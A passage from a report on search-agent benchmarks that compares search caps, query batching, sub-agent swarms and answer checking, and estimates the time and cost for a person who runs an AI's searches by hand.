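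| Run | Gold document appears | Agent answers | Counted as correct in the estimate for 20 searches | Correct if the software stops the run at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Search 6 | Search 10 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Search 15 | Search 45 | Yes | No |
| C | Search 60 | Search 70 | No | No |

The estimate keeps two of the three correct answers, but a hard cap keeps only one. The difference could be large for gpt-oss-120b, since at least half of its runs used 33 or more searches. The estimate is best read as an upper limit, because it describes an agent that recognizes the right page and stops as soon as it has it.

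This partly explains why IterResearch's accuracy could still rise when its cap was raised beyond 100 turns. That experiment used a hard cap, so a run like B counted as a failure until the cap reached 45. IterResearch is also a different agent, and its turns include opening pages as well as searching.

The other main difference is the web. GLM 5.1 averaged about 22 calls per question on the fixed collection and about 65 on the web, counting both searches and opened pages. DeepSeek V4 Pro's average rose from about 31 to 81. The web questions were a different sample, but that is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

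A larger collection makes each search less productive because more irrelevant documents can rank near the top. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding millions of web pages to their collection, for a total of about 9.8 million documents. When they used each full question as a query, the share of supporting documents in the top 100 results fell from 47.7% to 37.6%. Some of the added pages may have been useful but not marked as such, so the true loss could be smaller.

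A hard cap does less harm when the data are limited and the answer is certain to be there, as with the factory records that Dragic and colleagues used. The figure of 20 searches is therefore more encouraging for someone searching a company archive than for someone searching the web.

Either way, a person who stops at 20 searches can still ask the AI for its best answer, which would be correct in some runs like B. The number of such runs is unknown, because measuring it would take a test that stops agents at 20 searches and makes them answer.

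### A better search engine

Changing only the search engine is a cleaner experiment than comparing agents, because the model, questions and documents stay the same. Chen and colleagues compared BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. BM25 is a long-established method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a model that represents texts as lists of numbers and matches those with similar meanings. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of searches in brackets.

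| Agent | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.90% (23.23) | 70.12% (21.74) |
| o3 | 49.28% (25.93) | 63.49% (23.97) |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 28.67% (19.45) | 42.89% (18.35) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.54% (11.22) | 36.14% (10.24) |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% (10.35) | 35.42% (8.67) |

With the better search engine, every agent in the table became at least 14 points more accurate while making one or two fewer searches. Nothing else changed, so better search results must have caused the improvement. The agents probably needed fewer follow-up queries because useful documents appeared sooner. This explanation fits *DeepStress*, where worse documents caused agents to search more.

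A person who already uses a modern web search engine shouldn't expect a gain this large from switching, because BM25 is a weak starting point for long, indirect questions. The gain may be more realistic for someone using an archive or library catalogue that only matches keywords. There, a person may help the AI more by knowing the right specialist terms or having access to a better database than by running another twenty queries.

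Reading more of each document also helped. In most of these tests, the agents saw only the first 512 tokens of each result. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.42% to 43.61%. On average, it made 10.03 searches per question instead of 8.67 and opened 1.85 documents. Opening two promising pages per question would add little to a person's work.

They also gave models all the supporting documents at the start, so the models didn't need to search. GPT-4.1 then answered 93.49% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B answered 83.25% correctly, up from 10.36% when it had to search with the better engine. Even a model that searches badly can answer most of these questions if someone else finds the documents.

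### Checking an answer instead of searching for another

Checking an agent's proposed answer usually takes fewer searches than finding it. Zeng and colleagues call this asymmetric verification. For example, one BrowseComp question asks for a video game released in 1992. The clues include that another game in its series appeared in a well-known record book and that a third was the first to have a Chinese dub. Thousands of games might fit the release date, but someone with a particular game in mind can check each clue in a few searches.

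To use this, Zeng and colleagues gave the same models a different instruction. The model lists the conditions in the question, searches for evidence on each one, and calculates

confidence = conditions confirmed by search ÷ all conditions in the question

If the searches confirmed three of a question's four conditions, the confidence would be 0.75. The table shows how many tool calls the models needed on average to find an answer and to check one.

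| Model and benchmark | Calls to find an answer | Calls to check it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5, BrowseComp | 75.3 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-2507, BrowseComp | 32.4 | 11.3 |
| Kimi K2, BrowseComp | 27.8 | 11.2 |
| GLM-4.5, Chinese version of BrowseComp | 48.3 | 9.0 |
| GLM-4.5, GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 17.4 | 10.6 |

Checking answers is a better use of extra calls than repeating the search. In one experiment, GLM-4.5 did eight shorter runs per question, using about 284 calls in total, and the most common answer was right 30.6% of the time. Checking the eight answers took about 50 more calls, and choosing the one with the highest confidence raised accuracy to 39.0%. With voting alone, GLM-4.5 needed 32 runs to reach 40.8%, or over 1,100 calls at the same number of calls per run.

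Few people would run even 284 searches by hand, but they can apply the same idea to a single answer. They can open a new chat, give it the question and the proposed answer, and ask for one or two queries to check each condition, instead of asking the AI to keep looking. If the answer fails a condition, they have a specific reason to search again. In the state bird question, checking the clues directly might have exposed GLM 5.1's mistake, unless the new chat misread the same clue.

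Checking an answer is little easier than finding it when a question has only one condition. For example, one question in xbench-DeepSearch is what the maximum context length of OpenAI's codex-1 agent was as of 18 May 2025. Someone who suspects the answer is 192,000 tokens still has to find the same page as someone who has no idea. On that benchmark, checking raised GLM-4.5's accuracy only from 67.6% to 68.0%.

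## Telling searches that must wait from searches that can run together

Many of an agent's searches don't need each other's results, so the total number of searches overstates the length of the chain. An agent comparing the birthplaces of ten people could look them up over ten turns or all in one. A person running the searches would type the same ten queries either way, but would return results to the AI ten times if the searches were spread over ten turns and only once if they were grouped together.

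### What makes one search depend on another

*FORT-Searcher* (2026), a paper on creating practice questions for search agents, gives a strict test. A later query depends on an earlier one if it needs a name, attribute or other fact that the earlier search revealed and the question didn't include. In the Varnholm example, "Edda Marrick born" depends on "Skarrow Point lighthouse engineer" because that search reveals Marrick's name. The dependency depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent queries on a route to the answer.

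*SearchAtlas* (2026), which maps how evidence passes between an agent's queries, divides questions much as *K-BrowseComp* does. Some have sequential constraints, and others have parallel constraints, which the agent can check in any order. In one sequential example, the agent finds a physical therapist by going from a 2023 article to the winner of an award, and then to a study presented at a conference. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) deliberately varies how much the parts of its test questions depend on each other, from largely independent parts to chains of several steps.

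The strict test leaves out a common reason to wait. An agent may check whether a query worked before rewording it, even if the new wording uses no new fact. When the clues can be searched in any order, the agent may still do better to start with the one that leaves the fewest candidates. A real run therefore tends to take more turns than the longest strict chain requires.

### A worked example

Suppose someone asks this question, which uses invented names: "A composer came from the same town as the founder of the Halden Prize and studied with the person who was organist of Brannoch Cathedral in 1921. One of the composer's operas premiered in the year the Tessel Bridge opened. Its librettist also edited the *Corran Herald*. Who was the librettist?" An agent could answer it with nine searches.

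| No. | Query | Result | Needs results of | Earliest turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Halden Prize founder" | Ivo Kest | – | 1 |
| 2 | "Brannoch Cathedral organist 1921" | Clara Lowen | – | 1 |
| 3 | "Tessel Bridge opening year" | 1934 | – | 1 |
| 4 | "Corran Herald editors" | Six names | – | 1 |
| 5 | "Ivo Kest born" | Orrin | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | "Clara Lowen pupils" | Eight names | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | "composers born in Orrin" | Twelve names; only Tam Verrick also studied with Lowen | 5 | 3 |
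| 8 | "Tam Verrick operas" | *The Salt Road* (1934) and two others | 6, 7 | 4 |
| 9 | "The Salt Road librettist" | Nell Arden, one of the six editors | 3, 8 | 5 |

The longest dependent chain has five searches (1, 5, 7, 8 and 9), so an agent that sends every query as soon as it can finishes searching in five turns, averaging 1.8 searches per turn. Four of those turns must wait for an earlier result, so the sequential depth is four. An agent that sends one query at a time needs nine turns.

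A failed search can add far more searches than turns. If search 6 found nothing, the agent could look up the teachers of all twelve composers from Orrin in a single turn. That would raise the number of searches from 9 to 21, but the number of turns only from 5 to 6.

The length of the chain also depends on how the question is worded. If the question included Ivo Kest's name instead of describing him as the founder of a prize, the agent could skip search 1 and finish in four turns. It would save the same turn if its model could produce the founder's name without searching.

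*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026), a design for agent software, gives the general rule for timing. If the software runs each step as soon as its inputs are ready, the total time is

L = the largest sum of step times along any dependent chain

At ten seconds per search, the example would take 50 seconds instead of 90, ignoring the time the model spends thinking. The rule assumes that independent steps run at the same time. One person would still have to type the four queries of turn 1 one after another, so batching would save no typing, but that person would wait for the model to read and reason five times instead of nine.

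### The same accuracy in fewer turns

Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *W&D*, tested how far batching can replace turns. They ran GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort on the first 100 BrowseComp questions. GPT-5 had a Google-based search tool and a page reader that used another model to extract the details GPT-5 asked for. Before each turn, an automated message told GPT-5 how many tool calls to make and how many turns remained. When it ran out of turns, it had to answer with what it had found.

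The table shows some of the results. The last column is an estimate. It is the number of calls requested per turn times the average number of turns, not counting the turn in which GPT-5 gave its answer.

| Calls per turn | Cap on turns | Accuracy | Average turns | Tool calls (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 44% | 9.7 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 48% | 9.2 | 25 |
| 8 | 10 | 56% | 10.0 | 72 |
| 3 | 25 | 68% | 16.0 | 45 |
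| 8 | 25 | 67% | 13.4 | 99 |
| 1 | 100 | 66% | 45.7 | 45 |
| 3 | 100 | 68% | 23.8 | 68 |
| 8 | 100 | 63% | 15.2 | 114 |

With a cap of 100 turns, making three calls per turn instead of one cut the average run from 45.7 turns to 23.8, with about the same accuracy. It also cut the average time from about 25 minutes to 15, and the total cost of the 100 questions from $102.50 to $65.70.

The saving was even larger with three calls per turn and a cap of 25. GPT-5 made about as many calls as it did one at a time, in roughly a third of the turns. It wrote the second and third calls in each batch without seeing the result of the one before, so it could choose about two-thirds of its calls without that result and still reach about the same accuracy.

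When the agent was limited to 10 turns, accuracy rose with every increase in calls per turn, from 44% with one call to 56% with eight. With a limit of 100 turns, accuracy was highest with two or three calls per turn (68%) and lower with five (60%) or eight (63%). These scores have a standard error of nearly five points, so the drop could be due to chance. But going beyond three calls per turn showed no sign of helping at the higher limit.

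Making several calls per turn couldn't fully replace taking more turns. With eight calls per turn and a cap of 10 turns, GPT-5 made about 72 calls and scored 56%, whereas it scored 66% with about 45 calls made one at a time. Raising the cap to 25 turns increased the eight-call score to 67%, although GPT-5 used only 13.4 turns on average. Many of the questions apparently needed somewhat more than ten rounds of reading results and reacting to them.

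This partly supports the premise that most searches depend on earlier results. A person probably couldn't answer many BrowseComp questions by working through one long list of queries. But returning results about 15 times, for three requests each time, might work as well as returning them 45 times, one at a time. Some of those requests would be to open a page, since Lin, Liew and colleagues counted both searches and page readings.

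The benefit depends on the model. With three calls per turn, DeepSeek-V3.2's average run fell from 78.0 turns to 52.5, and its accuracy hardly changed (38% and 39%). Qwen3-235B's runs grew from 18.5 turns to 52.1, and its accuracy rose from 8% to 11%.

### When to send more queries at once

Lin, Liew and colleagues also varied the number of calls during a run, with a cap of 100 turns.

| Calls per turn | Accuracy | Average turns |
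|---|---|---|
| Always one | 66% | 45.7 |
| Always three | 68% | 23.8 |
| One, then two, then three | 63% | 36.5 |
| Three, then two, then one | 74% | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 chooses between one and four | 72% | 26.6 |

They take the high score for the decreasing schedule as evidence that agents should explore widely at first and then narrow their search. However, this schedule set three calls for each of the first 25 turns, the same as the version that always made three, and the average run ended before the two differed. The six-point gain must therefore come from runs longer than 25 turns or from chance. Chance is a real possibility, because always making three calls scored 73% when the cap was 150.

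When GPT-5 chose how many calls to make each turn, it did about as well as the best fixed schedule. It had to estimate its progress before each turn and follow a general instruction to make more calls early on. This result is more useful to a person running the searches, who may not need to decide the size of each batch.

Batching can improve accuracy as well as speed. In one of the runs that Lin, Liew and colleagues examined, an agent that searched one query at a time put a referee's nationality, yellow cards, substitutions and several years into a single query about a football match, and got poor results. The batching agent used separate queries to look for lists of referees at the 1990 and 1994 World Cups.

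In another run, the page reader failed to load a document about university fees and returned a made-up answer. The agent making single calls accepted it. The batching agent had tried the document several times, noticed that the answers disagreed, and searched again. A person opening the document would see at once that it hadn't loaded, so this benefit matters less when a person runs the searches. These cases are also hand-picked, so they can't show how much each benefit contributes.

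### How much agents batch by choice

Agents differ widely in how many searches they send per turn when nobody sets the number. In Liu and Zhu's tests on BrowseComp-Plus, GLM 5.1 averaged 1.87 searches per turn and finished in 10.6 search turns. Kimi K2.6 sent about one search per turn, took 27.1 turns, and was five points less accurate. GLM 5.1 also made fewer searches in total, about 20 compared with 27, so sending searches together explains only a little over half of the difference in turns.

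On the question about the state bird, Kimi K2.6 checked capitals such as Austin and Olympia with one search per turn, although it could have sent many of these queries together. Its 27 turns were therefore not a chain of 27 dependent searches.

When Liu and Zhu compared agents on the same question, those that batched more searches tended to be more accurate. One standard deviation more batching was associated with accuracy 2 to 4 points higher, even after they controlled for general differences between the agents and for how much of the evidence each had found. But batching doesn't guarantee accuracy. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 1.74 searches per turn, almost as many as GLM 5.1, but answered only 55.2% of the questions correctly.

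### Dividing a question among sub-agents

Batching keeps all the searches in one agent's context. Some systems instead give parts of the question to separate agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a lead agent that plans the research and creates three to five sub-agents, which search at the same time. Each sub-agent can also use three or more tools at once. The lead agent reads their reports and decides whether to create more sub-agents.

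A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal tests. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. Sub-agents can split this task because the search for one company's board doesn't depend on the search for another's.

Some of the gain may come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many, so the sub-agents nearly quadrupled token use. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic thinks such systems succeed mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem.

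In Anthropic's research system, running sub-agents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex requests. But the lead agent waits for every sub-agent in a group to finish, so one slow sub-agent can delay everything. Anthropic also considers these systems a poor fit for tasks with many dependencies between agents. The lead agent is instructed to do any quick initial investigation itself before creating the sub-agents, according to the prompt Willison (2025, *Anthropic*) quotes in a blog post.

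Under Anthropic's guidelines for the lead agent, a simple factual question gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, while a direct comparison may get two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each. The comparison would then take 20 to 60 calls in total, but no sub-agent would make more than 15. A sub-agent that made three calls at a time could finish in about five turns.

*The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever* (2026) describes a way to reduce the waiting. Each branch of a question starts reasoning as soon as all the documents assigned to it have arrived, even if other branches are still waiting for theirs. The paper treats a comparison as two branches and a dependent chain as one. The method helps much less on a chain because no second branch can go ahead.

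### Measuring the longest chain in a swarm

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI's technical report on the model that introduced its agent swarm, measures the longest chain directly. It divides a run into stages. In each one, the main agent either uses a tool itself or creates a group of sub-agents that work at the same time. The number of critical steps is

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t))

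Here S_main(t) is the number of steps the main agent takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by sub-agent i. Only the longest-running sub-agent in each group adds to the total.

Suppose a main agent divides the question about the librettist among three sub-agents. One finds the composers born in Orrin (searches 1, 5 and 7), another finds Lowen's pupils (2 and 6), and the last finds the year and the newspaper's editors (3 and 4, sent together). The main agent then runs searches 8 and 9 itself. Leaving out the final answer, the critical steps are

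(1 + 3) + 1 + 1 = 6

A single agent that batched its queries would need five. The sub-agents can't shorten a chain of searches that each depend on the one before, and delegating the work adds a step. Sub-agents are worth using when each part needs many searches, or when the results wouldn't fit in one agent's context.

In training, Moonshot AI limited the swarm's critical steps instead of its total steps, so creating more sub-agents helped only if it shortened the longest branch. The reward included a bonus for creating sub-agents, because the main agent otherwise tended to revert to working alone. A second bonus, for finished subtasks, discouraged it from creating sub-agents with nothing useful to do. Moonshot AI reduced both bonuses to zero by the end of training.

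Moonshot AI reports in its launch announcement for Kimi K2.5 that a single agent needed 3 to 4.5 times as many critical steps as a swarm of sub-agents to reach the same scores on WideSearch, a benchmark of broad information-gathering. The gap widened as the target score rose. A higher score requires finding more items, and sub-agents can look for many of them at once.

The saving appears smaller on BrowseComp, where each question has a single hidden answer. Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* reports that the swarm takes about 40% fewer critical steps than an agent that manages its context. A smaller saving would make sense if BrowseComp questions require longer chains of searches that depend on one another. But the page also reports accuracies of 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for the swarm, far below those in *Kimi K2.5*, so its figures probably come from an earlier model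 or a different test.

According to *Kimi K2.5*, the swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp and a single agent scored 60.6%. A single agent that discarded its context when it became too long scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm. Moonshot AI, the company that developed Kimi, made these measurements itself. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the company hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

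A chain can be long even when the main agent takes few steps. In the BrowseComp test, the main agent could take at most 15 steps, but each sub-agent could take up to 100. If the main agent created a new group of sub-agents at every step, the chain could in principle reach 15 × (1 + 100), or 1,515 critical steps.

Moonshot AI now runs its swarm on a newer model, Kimi K3. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests how well various language models can direct swarms. Part of its definition of a swarm is that the set of sub-agents is not fixed in advance. The main agent creates them as the task develops, so later sub-agents may depend on what earlier ones found.

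### Which arrangement shortens a person's wait

Batching and sub-agents divide the work of a single attempt. An agent can also repeat the whole task several times and choose among the answers, but this doesn't shorten the chain, because each attempt must go through all of it. Lin, Liew and colleagues add that separate lines of reasoning can duplicate each other's work because nothing coordinates them, whereas the calls in a batch come from the same round of reasoning.

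The table shows how a person would run the searches for the librettist question under each arrangement. For sub-agents, the person keeps a separate chat for each one and copies its findings into the main chat.

| Arrangement | Searches | Times the person returns text to an AI | Longest chain of returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query at a time | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Batching | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Three sub-agents | 9 | 9 | 6 |
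| Three repeats, each with batching | 27 | 15 | 5 |

For one person, batching is the best of these because it gives the shortest chain and the fewest returns without adding searches. Sub-agents also shorten the chain, but the person still has to return text nine times, and can save time only by working on one chat while waiting for the AI in another. Three people could each take one sub-agent's chat, and their total wait would then depend on the longest chain. Repeats triple the searching in this example, and Zhao and colleagues' sixteen attempts per question on LoHoSearch would multiply it by sixteen.

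## Working out what it costs a person to run the searches

Batching reduces the number of times a person must return results, but the time it saves depends on how long each search and each wait takes. A simple formula combines them:

time = N × s + D × w

N is the number of searches, and s is the time it takes to run one and return its results to the AI. D is the number of turns in which the AI requests searches, and w is the delay before the person attends to each turn. This delay is the AI's thinking time plus the time the person takes to notice that the AI has finished.

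The formula leaves out the time spent opening extra pages, starting over and checking the final answer. Since both terms are simple products, using the average values of N and D gives the average time.

To illustrate, the table applies invented values of 1 minute for s and 2 minutes for w to four cases. Two use the averages for GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 in Liu and Zhu's tests on BrowseComp-Plus. The other two use Google's estimate of 80 searches for a typical research request and the top of Kimi K2 Thinking's advertised range, treating every call as a search and assuming one search per turn.

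| Case | Searches | Turns | Running searches | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 20 | 10.6 | 20 min | 21 min | 41 min |
| Kimi K2.6 | 27 | 27 | 27 min | 54 min | 81 min |
| Typical research request | 80 | 80 | 80 min | 160 min | 4 hours |
| Longest advertised run | 300 | 300 | 5 hours | 10 hours | 15 hours |

Waiting takes up two-thirds of the time when the AI sends one query per turn, because w is twice s. GLM 5.1 sends nearly two queries per turn, so the two terms are almost equal.

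The total time until the answer arrives includes waiting, so it can be much longer than the person's working time. Someone who does other work during the waits would spend about 20 minutes on GLM 5.1's searches, but the answer would still take 41 minutes to arrive.

These GLM 5.1 figures come from a small, fixed collection of documents. On the open web, the same agent averaged about 65 calls per question, including those that opened pages. If it batched them at the same rate, the total time would be about two and a quarter hours.

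### How long one search takes by hand

The nearest measurements of s come from studies of people browsing the web by themselves. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) is a benchmark of 130 realistic tasks, such as choosing several pieces of furniture within a budget. Seven people worked on 30 of the tasks, three to each task. On average, each attempt took 18.4 minutes and involved visiting 110 web pages, or about ten seconds per page. People probably clicked through many of these pages without reading much.

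Copying a page of search results might take about ten seconds, which is a reasonable low value for s. If the AI also needs the text of five results, the person has to copy six pages, which takes a minute at the same pace.

Careful reading takes much longer. In *WideSearch*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to fill in large tables from the web, such as a list of every concert on a singer's tours. Two people did each of 100 tasks, and the researchers kept the more accurate person's timings. The average task took 2.33 hours and involved 44.1 pages, or about 190 seconds per page.

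Much of that time must have been spent filling in the table, since the benchmark's English answers contain 939 data points on average. Even at five seconds each, entering them would take 78 minutes. The 190 seconds is therefore a high value for s, suited to a person who reads each result and writes out the parts the AI needs.

Requests to find something within a website may take longer than ordinary searches. In *WebArena* (2023), five computer science graduate students took 110 seconds on average to complete short website tasks, and succeeded at 78% of them. They failed some tasks because they misread the request, for example by giving a travel distance instead of a travel time. A person carrying out an AI's requests could make the same mistake.

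People also rarely run long series of searches. The older search logs that Ning and colleagues cite average 1.7 queries per session, so even 20 in a row is far more than most people are used to. *Mind2Web 2* describes participants losing patience and missing details during long tasks, and one listed the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada, as an American institution. Someone running suggested queries has fewer decisions to make, but could still skip a query or paste the wrong result.

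### How long each wait takes

None of these studies had people run an AI's queries, so they don't measure w, but the agents' own timings show how short it could be. In the tests by Lin, Liew and colleagues, GPT-5 averaged about 33 seconds per turn when it made one call per turn, including the time spent searching and reading pages. A person who never looked away from the chat could expect to wait about half a minute or less per turn with that model.

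*QRAE* (2026), a paper on filtering search results before an agent reads them, separates the time the model spends thinking from the time its tools take. The table gives the averages per question without the filter.

| Benchmark | Where the agent searched | Reasoning | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| xbench-DeepSearch | Live web | 144.3 s | 131.7 s |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Local index | 28.2 s | 1.3 s |

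If a person runs the searches, only the tool time changes. The agent's reasoning time stays the same, and on the live web it was more than half of the total time.

*QRAE*'s filter uses signals inside the model to keep the most relevant half of the search results. With it, the agent made about 30% fewer search calls, and its success rate on xbench-DeepSearch rose from 38.4% to 44.6%. If a person were running the searches an AI requested, a similar drop would save them about 30% of the work. However, the filter requires access to the model's internals, which ordinary chat services don't offer.

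*DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues) describes a research agent from the Allen Institute for AI that was trained with reinforcement learning to search. Training on the live web was slow and expensive because a single run often needs hundreds of searches. The team therefore had software predict the queries an agent was likely to send, fetch relevant web pages once, and store them in a local index.

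The local index cut the average search wait per run from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds and search fees from $4,548 to $17.52. Agents trained on the local index did as well on the live web as agents trained on the live web itself. The finished model has only 4 billion parameters but scored 44.6% on BrowseComp.

If a run has 200 searches, 186 seconds works out to less than a second per search. A person would need 33 minutes at ten seconds per search, or 3 hours and 20 minutes at a minute each, not counting waits between turns. A local index would save them only about three minutes of waiting over the whole run and none of the copying and pasting.

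The delay can also be much longer than half a minute. If someone checks the chat every 20 minutes, each finished turn waits ten minutes on average. At a minute per search, GLM 5.1's 20 searches would then take about two hours, and Kimi K2.6's 27 about five. The number of turns matters most to someone who fits the searches around other work.

### The four cases with measured values

The next table repeats the four cases with w at 33 seconds. "Quick copying" uses 10 seconds per search, the time per page in *Mind2Web 2*. "Careful reading" uses 190 seconds, the time per page in *WideSearch*.

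| Searches | Turns | Quick copying | Careful reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.6 | 9 min | 69 min |
| 27 | 27 | 19 min | 1 h 40 min |
| 80 | 80 | 57 min | 5 hours |
| 300 | 300 | 3.6 hours | 18.6 hours |

How a person handles the results can therefore change the total time by a factor of five or more. Someone who copies them quickly spends most of the time waiting for the AI, while someone who reads them carefully spends nearly all of it on the searches.

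This also determines how much batching can save. If the AI sends b searches per turn, the formula becomes

time = N × (s + w ÷ b)

Waiting takes longer than searching whenever b is smaller than w ÷ s. The table shows the effect on the request that needs 80 searches.

| Searches per turn | Turns | Illustrative values | Quick copying | Careful reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 240 min | 57 min | 297 min |
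| 3 | 27 | 134 min | 28 min | 268 min |
| 10 | 8 | 96 min | 18 min | 258 min |

Sending three searches at a time halves the total time if the person copies quickly, but saves only about a tenth if they read carefully. A batch of three always removes about two-thirds of the waiting, so larger batches can save little more. Larger batches also didn't make GPT-5 more accurate when it had plenty of turns.

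A person who reads everything carefully would save more time by letting the AI do some of the reading. For 80 searches sent three at a time, copying quickly instead of reading carefully saves four hours.

### How people do without an AI's queries

A person searching alone is also a useful comparison, because an agent may be unavailable or unsuitable. In studies that give people and agents similar tasks, the results vary widely with the type of task.

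*LiveBrowseComp* tested the same people on questions from BrowseComp and on its own questions, which depend on facts published in the previous 90 days. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), another benchmark built on recent facts, gave six people 100 questions each. They could use a web browser but no AI, and had up to two hours per question. The table also includes the 30-minute test in *K-BrowseComp*.

| Test | Time people had | People's success | Agents' success |
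|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, in *LiveBrowseComp* | At least 2 hours before giving up | 30% | 51–77% |
| *LiveBrowseComp*'s own questions | At least 2 hours before giving up | 31% | 28–43% |
| *EvoBrowseComp* | Up to 2 hours | 22% | Best agent 46% in English, 38% in Chinese |
| *K-BrowseComp*, 60 questions | Up to 30 minutes | 15% | 43% (GPT-5.5) |
| *Mind2Web 2* | 18.4 minutes on average | 54% | 28% (OpenAI Deep Research) |
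| *WideSearch* | Unlimited | 20% | 5% (best agent) |

Agents usually did better than people on questions with one hidden answer, partly because the benchmarks exclude questions that people solve quickly. *LiveBrowseComp* discarded any question that one of three testers solved within 30 minutes, and BrowseComp's writers used a similar ten-minute check.

People did better on *Mind2Web 2* and *WideSearch*, whose answers have many parts, but both studies tested models from 2025. OpenAI Deep Research took 8.4 minutes per task in *Mind2Web 2*, less than half as long as people took. People attempted only 30 of the tasks, so the comparison is approximate.

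*WideSearch* counts an answer table as a failure if any entry is wrong or missing. The human success rate in the table above comes from ten people who did two tasks each and could use any tool, including AI assistants. They averaged 82.4% on a score that gives credit for individual entries, compared with 62.2% for the best agent.

People do much worse when time is short. *VeriWeb* (2025) gave five people 12 minutes per task, about as long as deep-research agents took. Their completion rate was 47% at the easiest of five difficulty levels and 1% at the hardest. According to the paper, people would probably complete nearly all the tasks without a time limit.

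These results give a rough estimate of how long a person working alone takes per correct answer. People spent at least two hours on each of the 70% of BrowseComp questions they failed to solve, which comes to at least 4.7 hours per correct answer (0.7 × 2 ÷ 0.3), before counting the time spent on the questions they solved. The same calculation gives at least 7 hours for *EvoBrowseComp*. In *K-BrowseComp*, the 44 attempts that ran out of time took 22 hours in total, or about 2.4 hours for each of the nine correct answers.

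Running an AI's queries should be faster. With the illustrative values and GLM 5.1's 64% accuracy on the open web, a person would need about 3.5 hours per correct answer, or about 47 minutes with quick copying. Both estimates assume the AI does as well when a person returns the results as when software does.

Agents in *EvoBrowseComp* could make at most 40 tool calls. A person would take two hours to make that many, assuming each call takes one minute and is followed by a two-minute wait. People who searched for up to two hours solved 22% of the questions, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 46.2% of the English ones within its 40 calls.

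### The cost of labour

The GPT-5 agent that Lin, Liew and colleagues tested cost about $1.03 per BrowseComp question with one call per turn and $0.66 with three, including model and tool fees. Smaller models cost less. Chen, Faria and colleagues compare agents on ten benchmarks at costs of up to about $0.25 per question.

Having a person run the searches saves only the search fees, because the AI still has to write the queries and read the results. That work makes up most of the cost, and the person's wages are added to it.

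*VeriWeb* gives a price of $20 per annotation for this kind of work. If an annotation is one task of 12 minutes, that is $100 an hour. The table uses this rate and an illustrative rate of $20 an hour, with s at 1 minute and w at 2 minutes.

| Searches | Turns | Searching only, at $20 an hour | Searching and waiting, at $20 an hour | Searching and waiting, at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.6 | $7 | $14 | $69 |
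| 27 | 27 | $9 | $27 | $135 |
| 80 | 80 | $27 | $80 | $400 |
| 300 | 300 | $100 | $300 | $1,500 |

At $20 an hour, $1.03 pays for about three minutes of work. The labour for 20 searches costs about that much only if the person copies each result in ten seconds and does other paid work during every wait.

*K-BrowseComp* puts its API fees (what developers pay to use models through software) at about $500 for the whole project, which included over 2,000 agent runs. At $20 an hour, the 22 hours that people spent on its unanswered questions would have cost $440.

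### What a person loses by stopping early

Stopping after 16 or 20 searches limits the time but also loses some correct answers. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy under Lin, Liew and colleagues' turn limits and the time a person would need for the average run, calculated from the illustrative values. Requests include both searches and page openings, and the last turn of each run contains only the answer.

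| Requests per turn | Limit on turns | Average requests | Accuracy | Person's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 44% | 26 min |
| 1 | 25 | 19 | 55% | 58 min |
| 1 | 50 | 31 | 60% | 93 min |
| 1 | 100 | 45 | 66% | 134 min |
| 3 | 25 | 45 | 68% | 75 min |

A limit of 10 turns allows nine single requests, and a limit of 25 allows 24. If accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling between those limits, GPT-5 would score about 50% after 16 requests and 53% after 20. Those scores would be about 16 and 13 percentage points below the 66% it scored with a limit of 100 turns. These differences are rough because each score has a standard error of about five points.

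By this estimate, GPT-5 would keep about 80% of its accuracy after 20 requests, somewhat below Liu and Zhu's estimated maximum of 86.3% to 92.4% for an agent after 20 searches on a fixed collection. Weaker agents may lose far more. IterResearch had found only about 36% of its eventual correct answers by turn 32, so it would have found even fewer by turn 16.

The later requests take a person a lot of time for the accuracy they add. Raising the limit from 25 turns to 100, with one request per turn, adds 76 minutes per question and raises accuracy by 11 points. That is about 11.5 hours for each additional correct answer. Keeping the limit at 25 turns but making three requests in each adds only 17 minutes and raises accuracy by 13 points, or a little over two hours for each additional correct answer. Someone with about an hour would do better to ask for three queries at a time than to spend the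 hour running single queries.

The model's reasoning effort also matters if the person plans to stop at a fixed number of searches. *EvoBrowseComp* tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash at three reasoning-effort settings with a limit of 40 tool calls. The table shows the results on the English questions.

| Setting | Accuracy | Questions on which it exceeded the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 27.2% | 51.8% |
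| High effort | 34.5% | 38.8% |
| Maximum effort | 16.5% | 75.5% |

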